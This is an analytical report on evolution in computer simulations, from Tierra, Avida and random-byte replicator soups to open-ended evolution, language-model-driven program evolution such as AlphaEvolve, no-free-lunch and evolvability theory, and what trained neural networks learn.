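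The offspring is a parasite that can't reproduce alone but has much less to copy. Parasites typically appeared within the first few million instructions, which took well under an hour on the laptop Ray used (own arithmetic). Some programs of 79 instructions then evolved resistance. Others became hyper-parasites. When a parasite runs a hyper-parasite's copying routine, the hyper-parasite keeps control and makes the parasite copy the hyper-parasite from then on.

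Nobody designed these relationships, but Ray wrote the ancestor and designed a special machine language for it, with only 32 instructions and no numerical addresses. Ordinary machine languages are "brittle", meaning that almost any mutation breaks a program. Tierra therefore skips two of the hardest steps by starting with a working replicator and a language that tolerates mutations.

### A ladder of rewards in Avida

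Avida is a similar system in which programs can earn extra running time by solving logic problems. Lenski, Ofria and colleagues (2003), in *The evolutionary origin of complex features*, used it to study how a complicated function evolves. The function, EQU, compares two strings of 32 bits and outputs a 1 wherever they match. The programs have only one logic instruction, called nand, and EQU needs at least five nand operations, coordinated with other instructions. In the main experiment, programs also earned rewards for eight simpler functions:

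| Functions | Fewest nand operations needed | Energy multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| NOT, NAND | 1 | 2 |
| AND, OR-NOT | 2 | 4 |
| OR, AND-NOT | 3 | 8 |
| NOR, XOR | 4 | 16 |
| EQU | 5 | 32 |

The rewards multiply together, so a program that performs all nine functions gets about 34 million times as much energy as an equally long program that performs none (own arithmetic).

Each population started with 3,600 copies of a hand-written program that could copy itself but perform none of the functions. In the population the team studied most closely, EQU appeared after 111 steps of mutation. Selection had kept the code for simpler functions because those functions earned energy, and later mutations reused that code. Of the 35 instructions the first EQU program needed, 22 also served simpler functions.

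Of the 111 steps, 18 were harmful. One of these came just before EQU appeared, and it destroyed the NAND function and cut the program's fitness by more than half. When the team reversed that mutation in the first EQU program, the program could no longer perform EQU.

The function EQU evolved in 23 of 50 populations when the team also rewarded simpler functions. It still evolved in 124 of 360 populations when the team removed the rewards for one or two of those simpler functions, but in none of 50 when the team rewarded only EQU.

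This is direct evidence against relying on computation alone, because the populations without the ladder tested more programs, averaging 21.5 million different genomes each compared with 12.2 million for those with it. According to Lenski and colleagues, 16 particular mutations could have turned the ancestor into an EQU program. With 26 possible instructions at each position, the chance of getting all 16 right at random is about 1 in 4 × 10^22, and the 50 populations without the ladder tested only about 10^9 genomes in total (own arithmetic). Many other programs also perform EQU, so the real odds were better, but still too low for this search.

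The team expected some readers to complain that it had "stacked the deck" by rewarding useful intermediate steps, and replied that evolutionary theory requires such steps. That is a fair defence of Darwin, but people chose which steps to reward, and removing eight of the nine rewards cut the success rate from nearly half to zero. People also chose EQU as a goal. Only the programs that performed it were undesigned, and the populations reached them by very different routes, taking between 51 and 721 steps.

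### Replicators from random bytes

*Computational Life* (Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues, 2024) started with a "soup" of 131,072 programs, each made of 64 random bytes, and used no hand-written ancestor or rewards. In each round, or epoch, the computer joined programs into random pairs, ran each pair as one program for at most 8,192 steps and then split it again. Ten of the 256 possible byte values are instructions. They move two pointers, copy a byte from one pointer's position to the other's, add one to a byte or subtract one from it, or start and end loops. A running program can therefore overwrite itself and its partner.

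One replicator that arose this way works as follows when it is on the left of a pair:

1. Both pointers start at the replicator's first byte.
2. The write pointer moves one place left, which takes it round to the last byte of the partner.
3. The program copies the byte at the read pointer to the write pointer's position.
4. The read pointer moves one place right.
5. The program loops back to move the write pointer again.

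After 64 rounds of this loop, the partner contains the replicator's bytes in reverse order. This replicator reads the same in both directions, so the reversed copy also works, and the pair splits into two replicators. If every replicator copied itself once per epoch, one could fill the soup in 17 epochs (this report's calculation). In practice, the program on the left often destroys a replicator on the right before the replicator can run. When the researchers added one replicator to a random soup, it took over within 128 epochs in only 22% of runs.

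In 40% of 1,000 runs that started from random bytes alone, replicators took over within about 16,000 epochs. A run that long takes at most 10^13 simple instructions, about as many operations as a leading chip can do in a hundredth of a second (own arithmetic, counting each instruction as one FLOP). Only 3 of 1,000 random soups had a takeover in the first 128 epochs, so replicators present at the start account for few of the takeovers. When there were no random mutations, replicators still took over in about half of the runs. The team concluded that replicators arise mostly because programs modify themselves and each other.

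A later paper that shares two of its authors disagrees. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), in *BFF*, built a detector for individual replicators and compared the soup with simply generating random programs:

| Source of the programs | Average number tested before the first replicator |
|---|---|
| Programs interacting in a soup | 5 million |
| Random bytes, all values equally likely | 29 million |
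| Random bytes, in the proportions that the soup writes | 1.7 million |
| Random bytes, half of them instructions | 450,000 |
| The same, with the value 64 counted among the instructions | 94,000 |

With the best mix of bytes, random sampling needs to test about one-fiftieth as many programs as the soup to find a replicator (own arithmetic). Knierim and colleagues also restricted how far programs could build on pieces of code that earlier interactions had copied together. Replicators still appeared but no longer took over the soup. In this system, interaction matters for spreading replicators but is not an especially good way to find the first one. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) mentions that the computer scientist John Koza had earlier found self-replicating programs by random search.

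The table also gives a rough estimate of how much design helps. Choosing the best mix required knowing which bytes are instructions and that a value of 64 helps line up the pointers with the two 64-byte programs. That knowledge cut the search about 300-fold compared with equally likely bytes (own arithmetic).

Some languages never produced a replicator. SUBLEQ has only one instruction, which subtracts one number from another and may then jump elsewhere in the program. The shortest replicator Agüera y Arcas and colleagues could write in it is 60 bytes long, or 25 in a modified version of the language. When the researchers put one of these replicators in the soup, it often took over, but none arose from random bytes in billions of executions. The chance of getting 25 particular bytes right at random is about 1 in 10^60, so the expected number of attempts exceeds the 10^58 FLOP estimated earlier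 for simulating the chemistry of all bacteria for three billion years (own arithmetic). Other replicators may exist, which would improve the odds, but each additional byte that has to be right can make the search up to 256 times longer.

### Why evolution in computers levels off

On Earth, replicators eventually led to animals, but simulated replicators usually stop becoming more complex much sooner. Standish's *Open-Ended Artificial Evolution*, for example, found that programs in Tierra grew longer during a run but not more complex. Researchers who want to avoid this plateau are looking for open-ended evolution, which keeps producing new and more complex forms.

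Researchers don't agree on what counts as open-ended evolution. According to *Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks* (2025), some accept a steady supply of new forms, while others require complexity that can grow without limit. *TerraLingua* (2026), which studies a simulated society of language-model agents with no goals set in advance, points out that researchers have to decide beforehand what to measure, but an open-ended system may produce kinds of novelty they didn't anticipate.

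Too little computation is the most convenient explanation, since faster computers would solve the problem. *Practical Steps Toward Indefinite Scalability* (2020) cites evidence that available computing power is at least part of the limit. The evidence comes from Geb, a simulated world in which creatures with neural networks compete and reproduce without a fitness function to rank them.

Channon, in *Maximum Individual Complexity is Indefinitely Scalable in Geb*, enlarged the world and the number of neurons a creature could have. Enlarging only one raised the complexity of the most complex creatures until it levelled off. When both grew together, complexity kept rising for as long as the runs lasted, years in some cases, but only logarithmically. If making the system ten times larger adds five units of complexity, making it a trillion times larger adds only sixty (own example). Channon (2024),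 in *Editorial Introduction*, calls faster growth the most significant remaining challenge.

A larger simulation can also behave differently for reasons unrelated to computation. In *Hash Chemistry*, Horiguchi and Sayama (2026) describe a grid on which connected clusters of coloured cells compete. A hash function, which turns any pattern into an effectively random but repeatable number, scores two clusters, and the winner copies itself over the loser. On grids up to 300 cells wide, clusters averaged two or three cells, although new patterns kept appearing. On grids 320 cells wide, which have only 14% more area, half of the runs produced runaway growth, and the average cluster size across all runs rose to about 1,900 cells.

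That leap did not come from scale alone. The edges of the grid had stopped clusters before they could grow large enough to dominate. When the two joined opposite edges, so that no cluster could run into a boundary, runaway growth occurred in 29 of 30 runs, even on grids 200 cells wide. The leap also wasn't clearly a gain in complexity, because one giant cluster filled about 65% of the grid and won by occupying space, regardless of its score.

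Another possible explanation is that **the world is too simple**. Tierra's programs have little to do except copy themselves and exploit each other, so they may eventually run out of things to adapt to. The best-known attempt to fix this is POET, which Rui Wang, Joel Lehman, Jeff Clune and Kenneth Stanley published in 2019. It evolves obstacle courses along with the simulated two-legged robots that walk them. The program mutates a course, for example by widening a gap, and keeps the new version only if it is neither too easy nor too hard for the current robots. It also occasionally tries robots on other courses, because a gait that evolved for stumps might work on gaps.

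POET's robots solved courses that robots couldn't learn from scratch, so the easier courses had prepared them for the harder ones without anyone planning the sequence. But POET eventually produced new challenges more slowly. In 2020 the team replaced its short list of obstacle types with a neural network that could generate almost any terrain, and the improved version kept producing new courses that its robots could solve for the rest of the run. This is good evidence that the limited range of terrain had been part of the problem. Still, POET rewards robots only for walking, however varied the terrain.

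Other creatures can also make a world richer. Horiguchi and Sayama made some contests work like rock-paper-scissors, where no option beats all the others. A moderate share of such contests produced the most new patterns, but when every contest was of this kind, clusters stayed small and simple.

If a simulation uses **the wrong representation**, mutations will rarely turn one working design into another, no matter how long it runs or how rich its world is. SUBLEQ is an extreme case, and Ray avoided ordinary machine code for the same reason. POET's upgrade is also evidence for this explanation, because it changed how the program encoded its courses. The explanations overlap, and an experiment that changes one condition often changes another.

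### Mutations from a language model

A language model can make sensible changes to a program far more often than random mutation does. *Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) uses one to evolve programs for Core War, a 1984 game in which programs share a computer's memory and compete to crash each other. GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, writes and rewrites the programs. Each round evolves a new program to do well against the champions of all earlier rounds.

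Programs that the model wrote in one attempt beat 1.7% of the human-written ones. Programs evolved against a single human-written opponent beat or drew with about 28%, but they had overfitted to that opponent. Programs evolved over many rounds against a growing list of champions became more general, and one of them beat or drew with about 85% of the human-written programs.

This system also slowed down, with the programs' behaviour changing less each round. Some of the slowing follows from the set-up, because each new champion makes up a smaller share of the opposition. Independent runs converged on similar behaviour, which Kumar and colleagues didn't expect, although the code stayed different. In preliminary tests, larger language models didn't improve the results significantly.

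AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, applies the same idea to useful problems. A language model mutates the better programs in a population, and an evaluator that the user typically writes acts as the fitness function (*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, 2025). AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4×4 tables of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than a method from 1969 needs.

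Writing that function can take a lot of work. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months finding the constraints and rewards that led AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. For the matrix problem, people also supplied a skeleton of the program.

*What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu et al., 2026) examined 121 runs of four similar systems. A typical run made a few large gains and then stayed flat. About 30% of the lines that the models added were identical to lines deleted earlier in the same program's ancestry. The team also took programs from the middle of mathematical runs and spent 24 trials adjusting only their numerical settings. In 13 of 15 cases, this matched or beat the best program of the entire run. Much of the later "evolution" was therefore tuning, which doesn't require new ideas.

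Some researchers also use language models as judges. Horiguchi and Sayama cite work that evolves words by querying a model about pairs of them. OMNI-EPIC, a 2024 descendant of POET, uses one model to write new environments as code and another to judge whether they are interestingly different from earlier ones. Such a judge can recognise novelty that its designers didn't think to measure, which might help with the problem *TerraLingua* raises. But the judge learned what people find interesting from human writing, just as the mutating model learned what a good program looks like from human code, so a system that uses either one starts with a great deal of human design.

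### How much design is hidden in the conditions?

A sceptic can say that all these experiments get out only what people put in. The table lists what people supplied in each case.

| System | What people supplied | What nobody specified | What more computation did by itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tierra | A working replicator and a language that tolerates mutation | Parasites, resistance and hyper-parasites | Made programs longer, but not more complex |
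| Avida | A working replicator and nine rewards | The programs that perform EQU | Didn't make up for the missing rewards |
| Random-byte soup | A language with short replicators, and a rule for pairing programs | The replicators | Produced replicators in some languages but not in SUBLEQ |
| POET | A robot, types of terrain and limits on difficulty | The courses and the gaits | Slowed down until people enriched the terrain |
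| Digital Red Queen | A game, a score and a language model | General-purpose fighting programs | Brought smaller and smaller changes |
| AlphaEvolve and similar systems | A scoring program, starting code and a language model | New algorithms | Mostly left the best score flat after early gains |

The sceptic is right about the conditions, but "what people put in" can't explain everything in the third column. Ray put in a replicator, and parasites evolved that exploit it. Choosing a language, however carefully, is not the same as writing the programs that evolve in it.

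The usual reply to sceptics is that nobody designed Earth's chemistry either, and it produced life. If so, suitable conditions can exist without a designer, but this doesn't show that they are common, because the observation selection effect applies to chemistry as much as to intelligence.

A better test uses conditions that people designed for some purpose other than producing replicators. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues ran random 16-byte programs on a simulated Z80, a processor from the 1970s. Several generations of replicators appeared. The early ones used the processor's method for storing temporary data, and later ones displaced them by using its instructions for copying blocks of memory. The team also got replicators on the similar Intel 8080.

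Even here the researchers helped, by making every memory address wrap around to a valid one so that random programs couldn't run off the end of their memory. Their experiments with Forth, another programming language, show how much such details matter. One instruction set produced replicators when programs met in pairs but none when all the code shared one long memory, even after the team adapted it in two ways. A different instruction set did produce replicators in the shared memory. So replicators don't need a language built for them, but a handful of hand-picked languages can't show how many possible chemistries would produce them.

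The reply also leaves out the work required, since a programmer has to simulate the chemistry or design a substitute that takes less computation. Design and computation can therefore replace each other to some extent. In the random-byte experiments, knowing which bytes mattered shortened the search by a factor of 300, and in Avida eight small rewards replaced a search that might have taken trillions of times as many programs.

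### What theory rules out

In 1997 David Wolpert and William Macready published the "no free lunch" theorems for search. Under these theorems, all search methods that never test the same candidate twice do equally well when their results are averaged over every possible way of scoring a set of candidates.

Suppose there are three candidates, each of which can score 0 or 1, so there are eight possible sets of scores (own example). Whichever candidate a search tries first scores 1 in four of the eight. If it does score 1, those four sets are still possible, and each remaining candidate scores 1 in two of them. The first result doesn't help in choosing the next candidate, so a clever method does no better than a random one.

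The theorems rule out a search method that works well on every problem without any assumptions. They don't rule out evolution, because they average over every possible set of scores, and in nearly all of those a candidate's score is unrelated to the scores of similar candidates. In the real world, a slightly longer beak usually works about as well as the original, and selection can use that regularity. The theorems imply that an evolving system has to suit its problem, but they leave open whether a designer or ordinary physics has to make it so. Wolpert and Macready also showed in 2005 that some methods do outperform others when the goal is to produce a champion through competition, as in self-play.

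Leslie Valiant's "Evolvability" (2009) examines what evolution can find in a reasonable time. Valiant, a computer scientist, treats an organism as a rule that responds to n conditions in its surroundings. The organism's fitness is how often its response agrees with that of an ideal rule, and selection can use only that score. A type of rule counts as evolvable if the population size and the number of generations needed grow no faster than some fixed power of n and of the accuracy required.

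If each condition is present half the time, independently of the others, evolution can find a rule such as "respond when conditions 2, 5 and 9 are all present", because getting part of the list right improves the score. Evolution can't find parity rules, under which an organism responds when an odd number of the conditions on a list are present. An organism whose list is wrong by just one condition agrees with the ideal exactly half the time, no better than one that responds at random, so selection can't favor lists that are nearly right.

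With 50 conditions there are about 10^15 possible lists, which a large computer could search. With 300 there are about 10^90, far beyond any total in this report (own arithmetic). In problems like this, a trillion times more computation would allow only about 40 more conditions. The EQU experiment without the ladder had a similar difficulty, since a program that could almost perform EQU received no reward.

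Valiant's theory rules out the general claim that enough selection can find anything, but it doesn't show that intelligence could not evolve. Humans exist, so either each step towards intelligence brought some advantage or Earth was extremely lucky. The theory also assumes a fixed ideal, while real organisms face changing surroundings and rivals, which can create new intermediate goals.

### Neural networks as a middle case

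Trained neural networks fall between designed machines and evolved ones. People choose the architecture, the data and the objective, and training sets the weights. Nobody decides what each weight should do, and researchers often have to analyze a trained network to find out how it works.

In 2023 Neel Nanda, Lawrence Chan and colleagues did this with a small network that had learned to add numbers on a "clock" with 113 hours, where 100 + 20 gives 7. The training data contained only pairs of numbers and their answers. The team found that the network treats each number as an angle and adds the angles using identities from school trigonometry, such as:

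cos(x + y) = cos x · cos y − sin x · sin y

The network then compares every possible answer with the combined angle and picks the best fit. It uses several rotation speeds at once, which makes near misses easier to reject. When the researchers removed the corresponding waves from the network, it could no longer do the task, so it had been relying on them.

Nobody had told the network to use trigonometry, but its architecture influenced what it learned. Later that year, Ziqian Zhong, Ziming Liu and colleagues found that modest changes to such a network could make it learn a different method for the same sums. A designer can therefore influence which mechanism a network learns without knowing what that mechanism will be.

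Neural networks also provide the best evidence that more computation can keep helping. In 2020 Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI measured how well language models predicted text as they grew. The prediction error fell smoothly over many orders of magnitude of computation, by about 11% for each tenfold increase (own arithmetic from their fitted curve). As in Geb, this worked only if several things grew together. Enlarging only the model or only the amount of text gave diminishing returns.

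More computation therefore had to come with more human-written data. Developers have also kept improving the algorithms, so a good part of the progress since 2020 came from better design rather than more chips.
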